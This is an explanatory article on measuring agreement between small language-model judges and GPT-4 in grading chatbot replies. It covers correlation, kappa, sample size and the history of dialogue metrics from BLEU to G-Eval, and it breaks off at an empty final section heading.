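# How well small instruction-tuned language models agree with GPT-4 when judging chatbot replies

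## What is compared, and how agreement is measured

Asking people to grade a chatbot's replies is the most trusted way to measure their quality, but it is slow and every grade costs money. Since 2023, researchers have often used a large language model instead, which they call a judge. The judge is usually GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists several drawbacks of using GPT-4 as a judge: the cost grows with every text graded, answers take time to arrive, data leaves the researcher's own network, and the company can change the model without telling anyone. A small model that anyone can download and run on one machine avoids most of these problems, so researchers would like to know whether it gives roughly the same grades as GPT-4. The result depends heavily on how agreement is measured, and on some measures a judge that gives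 every reply the same score does rather well.

### One reply, two scores

*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) includes a conversation between a hair stylist and a customer who wants a completely different haircut but isn't sure what style. The stylist suggests a shorter cut and adds, "We can always go longer if you change your mind." The reply is friendly, grammatical and on topic, but it makes no sense because cutting hair can't make it longer. GPT-4 flagged the mistake as a failure of common sense and gave the reply 2 out of 5.

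The judge is a function f(c, r) → s, where c is the context (everything in the conversation so far), r is the reply, and s is a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). This r is unrelated to Pearson's correlation coefficient, which comes up shortly and is also usually written r. Because the score depends only on c and r, the evaluation is reference-free, as *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines the term. An evaluation with a reference would also need a reply that a person had written for the same context.

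The haircut score is a turn-level grade, which rates one reply in its context. A dialogue-level grade rates a whole conversation, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. The usual method is to average the turn-level scores. Mendonça and colleagues instead took the lowest score, reasonably arguing that a conversation with one critical error is not a good conversation.

The same context and reply then go to a small model. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Laddha and colleagues set the limit for "small" at 14 billion parameters, which still fits on a single graphics card. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. The small model must also be instruction-tuned. After its first training, a language model only continues the text it receives, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses,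 until it answers a request such as "rate this reply from 1 to 5" with a rating. Researchers can then use the model without further training, giving it a prompt and perhaps a few graded examples, or they can train it on grading, which makes it a fine-tuned judge. The stronger model that supplies the grades for comparison or training is called the teacher, and in most of this work it is GPT-4.

If the small model gives the haircut reply a 4, that single disagreement with GPT-4 means little. Researchers therefore have both models score a large set of replies (12,237 in the test portion of Soda-Eval) and compute one number that measures how well the two lists of scores agree. Both models can misjudge a reply, so a small judge that matched GPT-4 perfectly would also repeat its mistakes.

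### Correlation

Most studies of dialogue judges report a correlation. Write x₁, x₂, … for the teacher's scores, y₁, y₂, … for the small judge's scores on the same replies, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For each reply, the top line multiplies the two scores' distances from their own lists' averages. The product is positive when both judges score the reply above their averages or both score it below, and negative when one scores it above and the other below. The bottom line divides by the spread of the two lists, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A value of 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, though, as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used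 for NLG Systems* (2020) points out, the two lists could still be related in some other way.

Raising or lowering all of a judge's scores by one point doesn't change r, because r uses each score only as a distance from that judge's average. Compressing the scores evenly into half the range doesn't change r either.

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks:

$$\rho = r\big(\mathrm{rank}(x),\, \mathrm{rank}(y)\big)$$

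The lowest score in a list gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on. Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. If two judges put three replies in the same order, but one scores them 1, 2 and 5 and the other 1, 2 and 3, ρ is 1 but r is somewhat lower because the scores are spaced differently.

Ties matter more with language models than with older metrics. A word-overlap metric returns a decimal, and two replies rarely get the same one. When a language model scores thousands of replies from 1 to 5, nearly every score ties with many others. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. (Meta-evaluation is testing a judge by comparing its grades with trusted ones.) They asked OpenAI models for the same grade up to ten times and averaged the answers to get finer scores. Finer scores raised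 Pearson and Spearman correlations with human graders when these were computed on individual texts. Correlations computed on each system's average score hardly changed. Part of the difference between two judges' correlations can therefore come from one judge having more possible scores.

### Eight replies and three judges

A small made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. GPT-4 grades eight replies, rating six faultless, one middling and one poor. Three small models then grade the same eight.

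| | Scores for the eight replies | Exact matches with GPT-4 | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | | | |
| Judge A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 0 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Judge C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6 of 8 | undefined | undefined |

Judge A scores every reply one point lower than GPT-4 does. Its scores differ from their average by the same amounts as GPT-4's do, so both correlations are 1, even though the two judges never give the same score.

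Judge B gives the same scores as GPT-4 except on the middling reply, which it rates as good. GPT-4's average score is 4.375 and Judge B's is 4.625. The products of the two judges' distances from their own averages add up to 7.125, and the squared distances add up to 9.875 for GPT-4 and 7.875 for Judge B. Dividing 7.125 by the square root of 9.875 × 7.875 gives r = 0.81.

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, with tied scores sharing the average of their positions. GPT-4's 2 gets rank 1, its 3 gets rank 2, and its six 5s occupy positions 3 to 8, so each gets rank 5.5. Judge B's 2 gets rank 1, and its seven 5s occupy positions 2 to 8, so each gets rank 5. Pearson's formula on these ranks gives 14 divided by the square root of 24.5 × 14, or 0.76. Textbooks often give a shortcut for Spearman, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a reply's two ranks and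 n is the number of replies. The shortcut gives 0.875 here because it is exact only when there are no ties, and five-point scores almost always have ties.

Judge C gives every reply a 5. Because its scores don't vary, the denominator of the correlation formula is zero and the correlation is undefined. Its exact-match rate still looks respectable, since it gives the same score as GPT-4 on three out of four replies.

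So a constant offset doesn't affect correlation, and a judge that never finds fault gets high raw agreement if most replies are good. Which defect matters more depends on how the scores will be used. Judge C is useless both for sorting replies from best to worst and for discarding every reply below 3. Judge A is good enough for sorting, but not for discarding, because it would throw out the middling reply that GPT-4 scored high enough to keep.

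The example also shows that when most scores are at the top of the scale, correlation depends heavily on the few bad replies. Suppose Judge B had marked down the middling reply but not the poor one, giving 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5. It would still match GPT-4 on seven of the eight replies, but r would fall from 0.81 to 0.47 and ρ from 0.76 to 0.54. Nearly all of that difference comes from the two replies that GPT-4 marked down. Real data can be just as lopsided. About 81% of GPT-4's scores in Soda-Eval are top marks, so a judge that always gave the top mark, as Judge C does, would match GPT-4 about four times out of five.

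Laddha and colleagues had small models score 80 conversations from 1 to 5 and compared the results with the scores of two much larger models. They counted a score of 4 or more as "good" and measured how often the small and large models agreed on that label. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed 70% of the time. But it gave similar scores to nearly every conversation, and its Spearman correlation with the larger models was 0.018, which is effectively zero.

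### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the standard repair for raw agreement. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Judge C agrees with GPT-4 on 75% of the replies, but 75% is also the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. Judge B agrees on 87.5%, compared with 67% expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.62. Judge A never agrees with GPT-4, and its kappa is slightly below 0.

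That last figure seems too low for a judge that ranks every reply correctly. Plain kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as being as bad as a 1 in place of a 5, which makes sense for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" but less so for marks on a scale. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for ordered scores. On the eight replies, weighted kappa is 0.71 for Judge A, 0.78 for Judge B and still 0 for Judge C. It is probably the fairest single measure here for grades from 1 to 5, since it counts the offset against Judge A without treating its grades as worthless, but studies of dialogue judges seldom report it.

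Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be much lower than raw agreement. In one medical study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), raw agreement between model and experts was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because one category dominated. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairs of chatbot answers. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement. The smallest open model tested, Qwen 3 8B, agreed with people 81% of the time and had a kappa of 0.41. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with them 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

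Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. If two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. The rest of the drop most likely arises because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, which are the hard cases. Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement overstates how good a judge is, but their headline gap has two causes. They are wrong that balanced labels raise chance agreement, which is highest when one label is much more common than the others.

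Kappa also has problems with lopsided data. If two judges each give top marks to 81% of replies, they would agree by chance 69% of the time on whether a reply deserves top marks. Kappa is calculated from the remaining 31%, so a few disagreements can lower it sharply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had this problem with safety labels, where almost every answer can be "no", so it reports the raw percentage alongside the corrected figures. For scores like GPT-4's, it is safer to consider a correlation, a kappa and the raw agreement together than to rely on any one of them.

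### Replies and chatbots

Studies that report a correlation between a judge and its standard can mean different things by it. Some correlate the scores of individual replies, called item-level correlation (or turn-level, when the items are single replies), while others average each chatbot's scores first and correlate the averages, called system-level correlation. Gao and colleagues distinguish four such groupings and complain that some researchers do not report which one they used. Their labels are slightly different, as they call a single pooled list of all replies "global" and keep "item level" for correlations computed within each chatbot and then averaged.

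System-level correlations are usually far higher than those for individual replies or dialogues. Yeh and colleagues tested 23 automatic metrics on ten sets of human-graded dialogues. In one dataset, USR, a metric built on a pre-GPT-4 language model, correlated with human grades at 0.41 over individual replies and 0.97 over system averages. In another, FlowScore, which also predates GPT-4, correlated at 0.15 over individual dialogues and 0.91 over systems. Machine translation shows the same pattern. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that the word-overlap metric BLEU correlates with human judgement above 0.9 per system and below 0.5 per sentence.

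Two judges correlate more strongly on chatbots' average scores than on single replies, because random errors cancel in an average. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) shows, for human grades, that the variance of an average over n items is the variance of a single grade divided by n. Suppose the chatbots under test differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each judge's score for a single reply also contains random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, independent of the other judge's error. Over individual replies, the correlation between the judges is 0.09/(0.09 + 1), or 0.08. Averaging 100 replies per chatbot reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.01, which raises the correlation to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90, even though the judges are no better at scoring a single reply.

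Averaging cancels a judge's errors only if they are random. If a judge overrates long replies and one chatbot writes long replies, that chatbot's average score will also be too high. In one of the datasets that Yeh and colleagues used, the metric DEB correlated with human grades at 0.21 across replies and −0.26 across systems.

High system-level agreement also does not make a judge fit for grading single replies. Chaganty and colleagues studied ROUGE-L, a metric that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Its scores correlated well with human judgement across question-answering systems, but the correlation was only 0.31 for individual answers from one system. Bad answers usually received low scores, but so did a great many correct ones. A developer could raise the ROUGE-L scores of those correct answers without human graders rating them any higher.

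For small judges and GPT-4, usually only the item-level figure is available. GPT-3.5 wrote all the dialogues behind Soda-Eval, so the dataset has no set of chatbots whose average scores could be compared. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 from that dataset should be compared with USR's item-level 0.41, since comparing it with the system-level 0.97 would be unfair to the small model.

### How many items are enough

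A correlation is an estimate, and its margin of error depends mainly on the number of data points. A standard approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the following 95% intervals for an observed correlation of 0.5.

| Items | 95% interval around r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| 12,237 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

Eight replies are only enough to illustrate a formula. The 80 conversations that Laddha and colleagues used are enough to tell a good judge from a useless one, but not a judge that scores 0.50 from one that scores 0.57. With the 12,237 replies in the Soda-Eval test set, differences of a few hundredths begin to be meaningful.

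Those intervals are somewhat too narrow for real dialogue data. Fisher's formula assumes independent items and roughly bell-shaped scores, but Soda-Eval has about twelve replies per conversation, and most of its scores are the same number. The bootstrap, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses for its kappas, is safer. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the statistic. Doing this many times shows how much the statistic varies. For dialogues, it makes sense to draw whole conversations instead of single replies.

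Statistical significance is a poor guide to agreement when there are very many replies or very few systems. Mendonça and colleagues note that all their correlations have p < 0.01, but with 12,237 replies any correlation above roughly 0.02 passes that test. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found every sentence-level correlation significant but only one system-level correlation, because there are so many more sentences than systems. Two of the datasets in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues had replies from just two systems. A straight line always fits two points, so every metric there has a system-level correlation of exactly 1 or −1. On one of these datasets, BLEU had a system-level correlation of 1 but a reply-level correlation of 0.08.

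Collecting more grades does not make up for having few chatbots to rank. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges each compare about 4,000 pairs of replies from nine systems, then compared the resulting rankings with a ranking from human votes. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Two judges reached 0.889 and two reached 0.667, but nine systems make only 36 pairs, so this difference amounts to four pairs. For all five judges, including the worst at 0.167, τ fell within the range that purely random errors would produce at the same rate of agreement.

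Gao and colleagues tested the point more generally, with 32 automatic metrics on 30 sets of human grades. They split each set in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half, and compared the two rankings. The τ between the rankings was 0.77 when they ranked the metrics by Pearson's r over all replies pooled together. It fell to 0.49 with Spearman's ρ over system averages, the lowest of the twelve combinations they tried.

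## 2016 to 2022, judging replies without a model answer

In the 2010s, researchers who scored chatbot replies automatically mostly used metrics from machine translation. They usually chose BLEU, which counts how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a reference that a person wrote. This makes some sense for translation, because the original sentence limits what a good translation can say, but a line of conversation limits the next line much less.

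### Many good answers to one question

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one friend asks another, "Why don't we go see a movie?" The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This reply is acceptable, but it shares no words with the reference.

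The version of BLEU that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words is

$$\text{BLEU-2} = b\,\sqrt{P_1 P_2}$$

P₁ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, P₂ is the same share for pairs of consecutive words, and b is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. For the Turing reply, P₁ and P₂ are both 0, so the score is 0. The made-up reply "I hate active stuff, let's do something active" contradicts itself but gets a BLEU-2 score of 0.70 out of 1. Seven of its eight words match (the second "active" doesn't count because the reference contains the word only once), as do five of its seven pairs, and the length penalty is 0.88.

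Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, because one context has many good replies. Extra references help, but as Yeh and colleagues point out, nobody can collect enough to cover every sensible reply.

Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five candidate replies: a line drawn at random, one written by a person for the study, and one from each of three chatbots of the time. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the conversation. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings barely agreed with the others', then computed Spearman correlations between each metric and the remaining ratings.

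| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the metrics' correlations differed significantly from zero. Even BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 on Twitter is uncertain. With 100 replies, its 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.52, and it dropped to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the". BLEU-4, which also looks at runs of three and four words, had nearly as high a correlation, but only because it was a noisy copy of BLEU-2. Only four replies got a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, and the ranking of the rest came from a small constant that programmers add to avoid zeros.

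The embedding average counts words with similar meanings as partial matches, so a reply can score well without using the same wording as the reference. It represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it, averages the lists over a reply, and measures how close the result is to the reference's average. This can give high scores to inappropriate replies. When a Twitter user wrote that they had never felt sadder, the embedding metrics gave a high score to the candidate reply "i'm just so happy for you", probably because "happy" has a similar list of numbers to "welcome", a word in the reference.

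A meaningless reply can also score well on word overlap. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, answered every message with the ten most common tokens in their data, ". i the , that a to it is of". This reply scored 25.6 on F-1, a word-overlap measure, while a real chatbot scored 22.

### The first metrics without a reference

Mehri and Eskenazi's alternative, also called USR, starts from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that guesses hidden words in a text. They first trained it further on conversations of the kind they wanted to grade. USR then computes two kinds of score:

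- It hides each word of the reply in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that RoBERTa gives to the hidden words. Garbled text gets low probabilities, so this score stands for how understandable and natural the reply is.
- A second copy of the model, trained to tell the reply that really followed a conversation from one drawn at random, gives the probability that this reply is the real one. A bland reply fits almost anywhere and turns up in both groups, so its probability should settle near one half. A reply that fits this conversation in particular should score higher.

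USR uses a regression to combine the scores into one overall grade. The U stands for "unsupervised", but the method is not entirely unsupervised, because the regression's weights came from human grades.

Those grades became a standard test set. Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 contexts each from Topical-Chat, a collection of human conversations in which the speakers had interesting facts to work in, and PersonaChat, a collection in which each speaker played a character. A single Transformer model, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, wrote four replies to each Topical-Chat context, using four ways of choosing the next word. Three older and simpler networks each wrote one reply to each PersonaChat context. Both sets also contain the original human reply to each context and a new one written by a person. Three dialogue researchers graded each reply on whether it was understandable,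 natural and interesting, whether it kept to the context and used the given fact, and how good it was overall.

USR's Spearman correlation with the overall grades was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.47 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.22 and 0.14 for BLEU-4. That is a real improvement, though the task was fairly easy. On Topical-Chat, the new human replies averaged 4.8 out of 5 and the Transformer's averaged between 2.3 and 2.8, so part of a metric's correlation could come just from distinguishing human replies from machine ones.

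A month later, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, dropped training altogether. Their FED metric relies on the fact that people's next remark often gives away what they thought of the last one. It uses DialoGPT, a dialogue model that had already learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges, and works out how likely the model is to continue the conversation with remarks that the researchers wrote in advance. For each quality there is a list of favourable remarks, p, and unfavourable ones, n. With c for the context and r for the reply, the score is

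$$\sum_i \log P(p_i \mid c, r) \;-\; \sum_i \log P(n_i \mid c, r)$$

Suppose DialoGPT gives the follow-up "Wow! Very interesting." a log-probability of −14 and "That's really boring." one of −17. The reply's score for being interesting is then −14 − (−17), or 3. These scores can rank replies, but a single score isn't meaningful by itself because some qualities have more unfavourable follow-ups than favourable ones. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) later simplified the method by adding up the log-probabilities of one fixed set of follow-ups.

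The FED dataset, released with the metric, contains 124 conversations. A person talks to Meena, a Google chatbot, in 40 of them, to Mitsuku, an older prize-winning chatbot, in 44, and to another person in the other 40. Five crowd workers graded three replies from each conversation and then the whole conversation. They judged whether each reply was interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct, semantically appropriate, understandable and fluent. They judged each conversation on coherence, recovery from errors, consistency, diversity, depth, likeability, understanding of the user, flexibility, informativeness and inquisitiveness. They also gave each reply and each conversation an overall grade.

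Meena averaged 4.19 on single replies, ahead of the humans at 3.85 and Mitsuku at 3.81. But on whole conversations the humans averaged highest at 4.60, followed by Meena at 4.11 and Mitsuku at 3.10.

FED's correlation with the overall grades was 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for conversations. With the same version of DialoGPT, it reached 0.41 for "interesting", but only 0.15 for "relevant" and 0.12 for "consistent". Mehri and Eskenazi offer a plausible explanation. Reddit users often react to dull comments, but they seldom remark that a comment was understandable or that a speaker contradicted an earlier statement.

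UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, comes closest to the way researchers now use language models as judges. It puts a question to the model, such as "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?", and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

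If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. For engagingness, UniEval adds up the scores of the reply's sentences instead, so a longer reply can score above 1.

The underlying model is a version of Google's T5 with about 800 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues first trained it on about 185,000 yes/no questions from existing datasets, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They had no large set of human grades for the next stage of training, so they created good and bad replies, 30,000 for each quality. For coherence, the bad examples were real replies from other conversations. For naturalness, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words in a good reply. For engagingness, they used a small DialoGPT model to generate replies from only one sentence, which produced lines like "i'm so glad i'm not the only one who thinks this" in a chat about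 the White House's first phone number.

Zhong and colleagues tested UniEval on the Topical-Chat grades from the USR paper. Averaged over four qualities, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the human grades, compared with 0.40 for USR and 0.26 for BLEU-4. UniEval also reached 0.47 on "understandable", a quality it was not trained on, when the researchers changed only the question in its input. No earlier metric covered here could score a new quality without new training or new hand-written remarks.

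### Away from home

UniEval's training conversations also came from Topical-Chat, and these metrics do much better on the data they were developed with. Yeh and colleagues ran USR and FED on each other's data. USR's correlation fell to 0.12 on FED's single replies and 0.06 on its whole conversations. FED's correlation was −0.14 on USR's Topical-Chat grades and 0.00 on its PersonaChat grades. Even on its own data, FED did worse than in the original paper, with correlations of 0.10 for replies and 0.32 for conversations.

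How well a metric works also depends on which chatbots wrote the replies. METEOR had a respectable Pearson correlation of 0.34 on the USR paper's Topical-Chat replies, but only 0.10 on a set of everyday conversations with replies from stronger systems. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap can pick out a poor reply full of irrelevant words, which weak chatbots often write, but can't rank replies that are all roughly on topic.

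By that standard, the USR and FED sets are now dated. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, quote a FED conversation in which Mitsuku answers "What kind of service are you providing them?" with "Is there only one?" Chatbots rarely make such blunders any more, and their mistakes are harder to find.

### How much people disagree

A metric's correlation with human grades can't be expected to reach 1, because the graders don't fully agree with each other. In the USR data, the average correlation between two people's overall grades was 0.72 on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on PersonaChat. For individual qualities across the two datasets, it ranged from 0.30 for being understandable to 0.81 for using the given fact, with both extremes on PersonaChat. Nearly every PersonaChat reply was understandable, so the 0.30 depends on a few exceptions.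 To understand one of them, a grader had to know that "cod" can mean the video game Call of Duty.

It is tempting to read 0.72 as the highest score a metric can get, but that's too low. Suppose each grade is a shared opinion plus a personal error, and the errors are independent. If two people's grades correlate at a, a perfect metric, meaning one that returned the shared opinion exactly, would correlate with the average of k people at

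$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,a}{1+(k-1)\,a}}$$

Researchers usually compare metrics with the average of the three grades in the USR data, so k is 3. The same assumptions give the correlation that a fourth person's grades would have with that average. The two middle columns below are rough because the formula is meant for Pearson correlations and these are Spearman correlations.

| Topical-Chat | Two people | Perfect metric (calculated) | Fourth person (calculated) | UniEval | USR |
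|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Keeps to the context | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Interesting | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Uses the fact | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

UniEval scores higher than the figure for agreement between two people on three of the four qualities. This doesn't show that it grades better than a person, because it is compared with a steadier target. A fourth person compared with the same target would probably still score higher than UniEval on all four. Human disagreement does limit how high a metric can score, but these metrics were well below that limit.

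The FED paper reports higher agreement, 0.82 for single replies and 0.83 for conversations, but these figures aren't comparable with the others. Mehri and Eskenazi correlated each grade with the average for the same item instead of with another person's grade. Their text describes an average that includes the grade itself, though a caption says it covers only the others. If the text is right, five people grading at random would score about 0.45. They also discarded the grade furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five grades is always that far away when people disagree, so the rule removes one grade from every such item. The 0.95 in the study by Liu and colleagues is high for a different reason, since it compares the averages of two groups of eleven or twelve people. Under the same assumptions, that implies a correlation of about 0.62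 between two single volunteers.

Some of the disagreement reflects graders valuing different qualities rather than error. When Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression for each grader of the USR data, one grader put most weight on naturalness and another cared more about whether the reply used the fact, so a metric that matched their average perfectly would still disagree with both.

### Altered replies

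A decent correlation on ordinary replies also says little about odd ones. In a 2023 competition on writing teachers' replies, one team found that adding "teacher:" to the front of a reply raised its score on DialogRPT, a metric that learned from Reddit votes. This prompted Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, to alter replies on purpose. They took 100 everyday conversations from a collection called DailyDialog and the 60 Topical-Chat contexts from the USR data, and made up to 20 bad versions of each human reply, of four kinds:

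- **Speaker tags:** "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of the reply.
- **Stock replies:** "Hello", "I don't know" and the like, whatever the conversation was about.
- **Broken grammar:** the reply without punctuation, with only its nouns, or with its words jumbled, reversed or repeated.
- **Repetition:** the previous line again, alone or in front of the real reply, or, in Topical-Chat, the given fact copied out.

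The researchers then counted how often a metric failed to score the original above the altered version. Ties seem to count as failures. They dropped DialogRPT before this step because its correlation with people's judgments was so low.

UniEval held up well against most of this, with failure rates of 7% or less for tags, stock replies and broken grammar. But it failed on 76% of cases where the reply just repeated what had been said, as when somebody in a DailyDialog conversation asks "What did you want to drink?" and gets the same question back. Its training probably explains this. The bad examples for coherence all came from other conversations, so none of them was bad because it stuck too closely to the conversation it was replying to. USR's second score was also trained on random replies and may well share this weakness, but Vasselli and colleagues didn't test USR or FED.

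On Topical-Chat, UniEval's failure rate for repetition was only 4%. Vasselli and colleagues suspect that this is because replies there are longer, averaging 23 tokens against 8 in DailyDialog. It seems at least as likely that UniEval did better on Topical-Chat because it was trained on that dataset and its questions suited it. For DailyDialog, the researchers had to rewrite one question and drop another, because those conversations come without facts.

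The researchers ran the same test on large language models prompted to give marks from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model before GPT-4, failed on 48% of the DailyDialog repetitions, and GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, failed on 6%. But GPT-4o also failed on 27% of the speaker tags, such as "user:", largely because it often gave the tagged reply and the original the same whole number. When the researchers averaged the five possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, the ties mostly disappeared and the failures fell to 3%. The correlation with people, measured by Kendall's τ, also fell, from 0.56 to 0.53, so anyone choosing by correlation alone would have picked the whole-number version, despite its higher failure rate on speaker tags.

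## 2023, GPT-4 becomes the standard judge

In early 2023, researchers began asking a chatbot for a grade, without the training data and hand-written follow-ups used by earlier metrics. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) gives a typical early prompt. It includes the name of the task, a definition of one quality, such as fluency, and a request for a score from 0 to 100.

On 29 March, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, a Microsoft team posted the G-Eval paper, which turned this kind of prompting into a fixed procedure.

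### What the judge reads and returns

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, build the prompt from five parts. To judge whether a chatbot's reply is engaging, the model receives:

1. The task, which is to rate one possible next reply in a conversation on one quality.
2. The criterion, with a meaning for each mark. A 1 is dull and generic, a 2 is somewhat interesting, and a 3 is very interesting or presents an interesting fact.
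3. A short list of steps to follow, which the model itself wrote beforehand from the first two parts.
4. The conversation, the fact that the reply should use, and the reply.
5. A form with a blank after "Engagingness:" and an instruction to fill in only the score.

To break the ties that whole-number marks produce, G-Eval averages the possible marks, weighting each mark sᵢ by the probability p(sᵢ) that the model gives it:

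$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

OpenAI didn't reveal GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 answers and estimated the probability of each mark from the share of answers that gave it. If 12 answers are 3 and 8 are 2, the reply scores 2.6.

The full procedure improved GPT-4's agreement with people only modestly. On human-graded news summaries, GPT-4's marks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with people's under the full procedure, compared with 0.479 when it was simply asked for marks from 1 to 5. The simple request did about the same as UniEval, which reached 0.474.

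On the Topical-Chat replies from the USR paper, G-Eval's average correlation over four qualities was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5. The G-Eval paper presents this as a large improvement on UniEval, listed at 0.42, but Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.58 for UniEval on the same four qualities. The two papers' figures for USR and BLEU-4 match, so the G-Eval paper's figure for UniEval is probably wrong, and GPT-4's true lead was close to zero. The real advance was that GPT-4 matched UniEval without any training for the task, whereas UniEval had been trained on Topical-Chat conversations.

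G-Eval scores one quality at a time. Scoring the 360 replies in Topical-Chat on four qualities, with 20 samples for each, takes 28,800 answers. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) gets scores for every quality from a single call, using a prompt that lists the qualities, the range for each, and a fixed output format. In one example, somebody warns a cat owner not to give the cat too much cream, and the owner replies, "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat." The model returns 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance, which seems harsh for a sensible reply.

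Lin and Chen mostly used Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The Spearman correlation between its grades and people's overall grades was 0.58 on Topical-Chat. On the FED data it was 0.51 for single replies and 0.71 for whole conversations, compared with the FED metric's original 0.21 and 0.44. But it was only 0.17 on conversations from DSTC9, a 2020 competition. When Lin and Chen let Claude sample its answer instead of always taking the most likely words, its average correlation on two other datasets fell from 0.38 to 0.33. Averaging many samples, as G-Eval does, should remove much of the noise from sampling.

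### Asking for reasons

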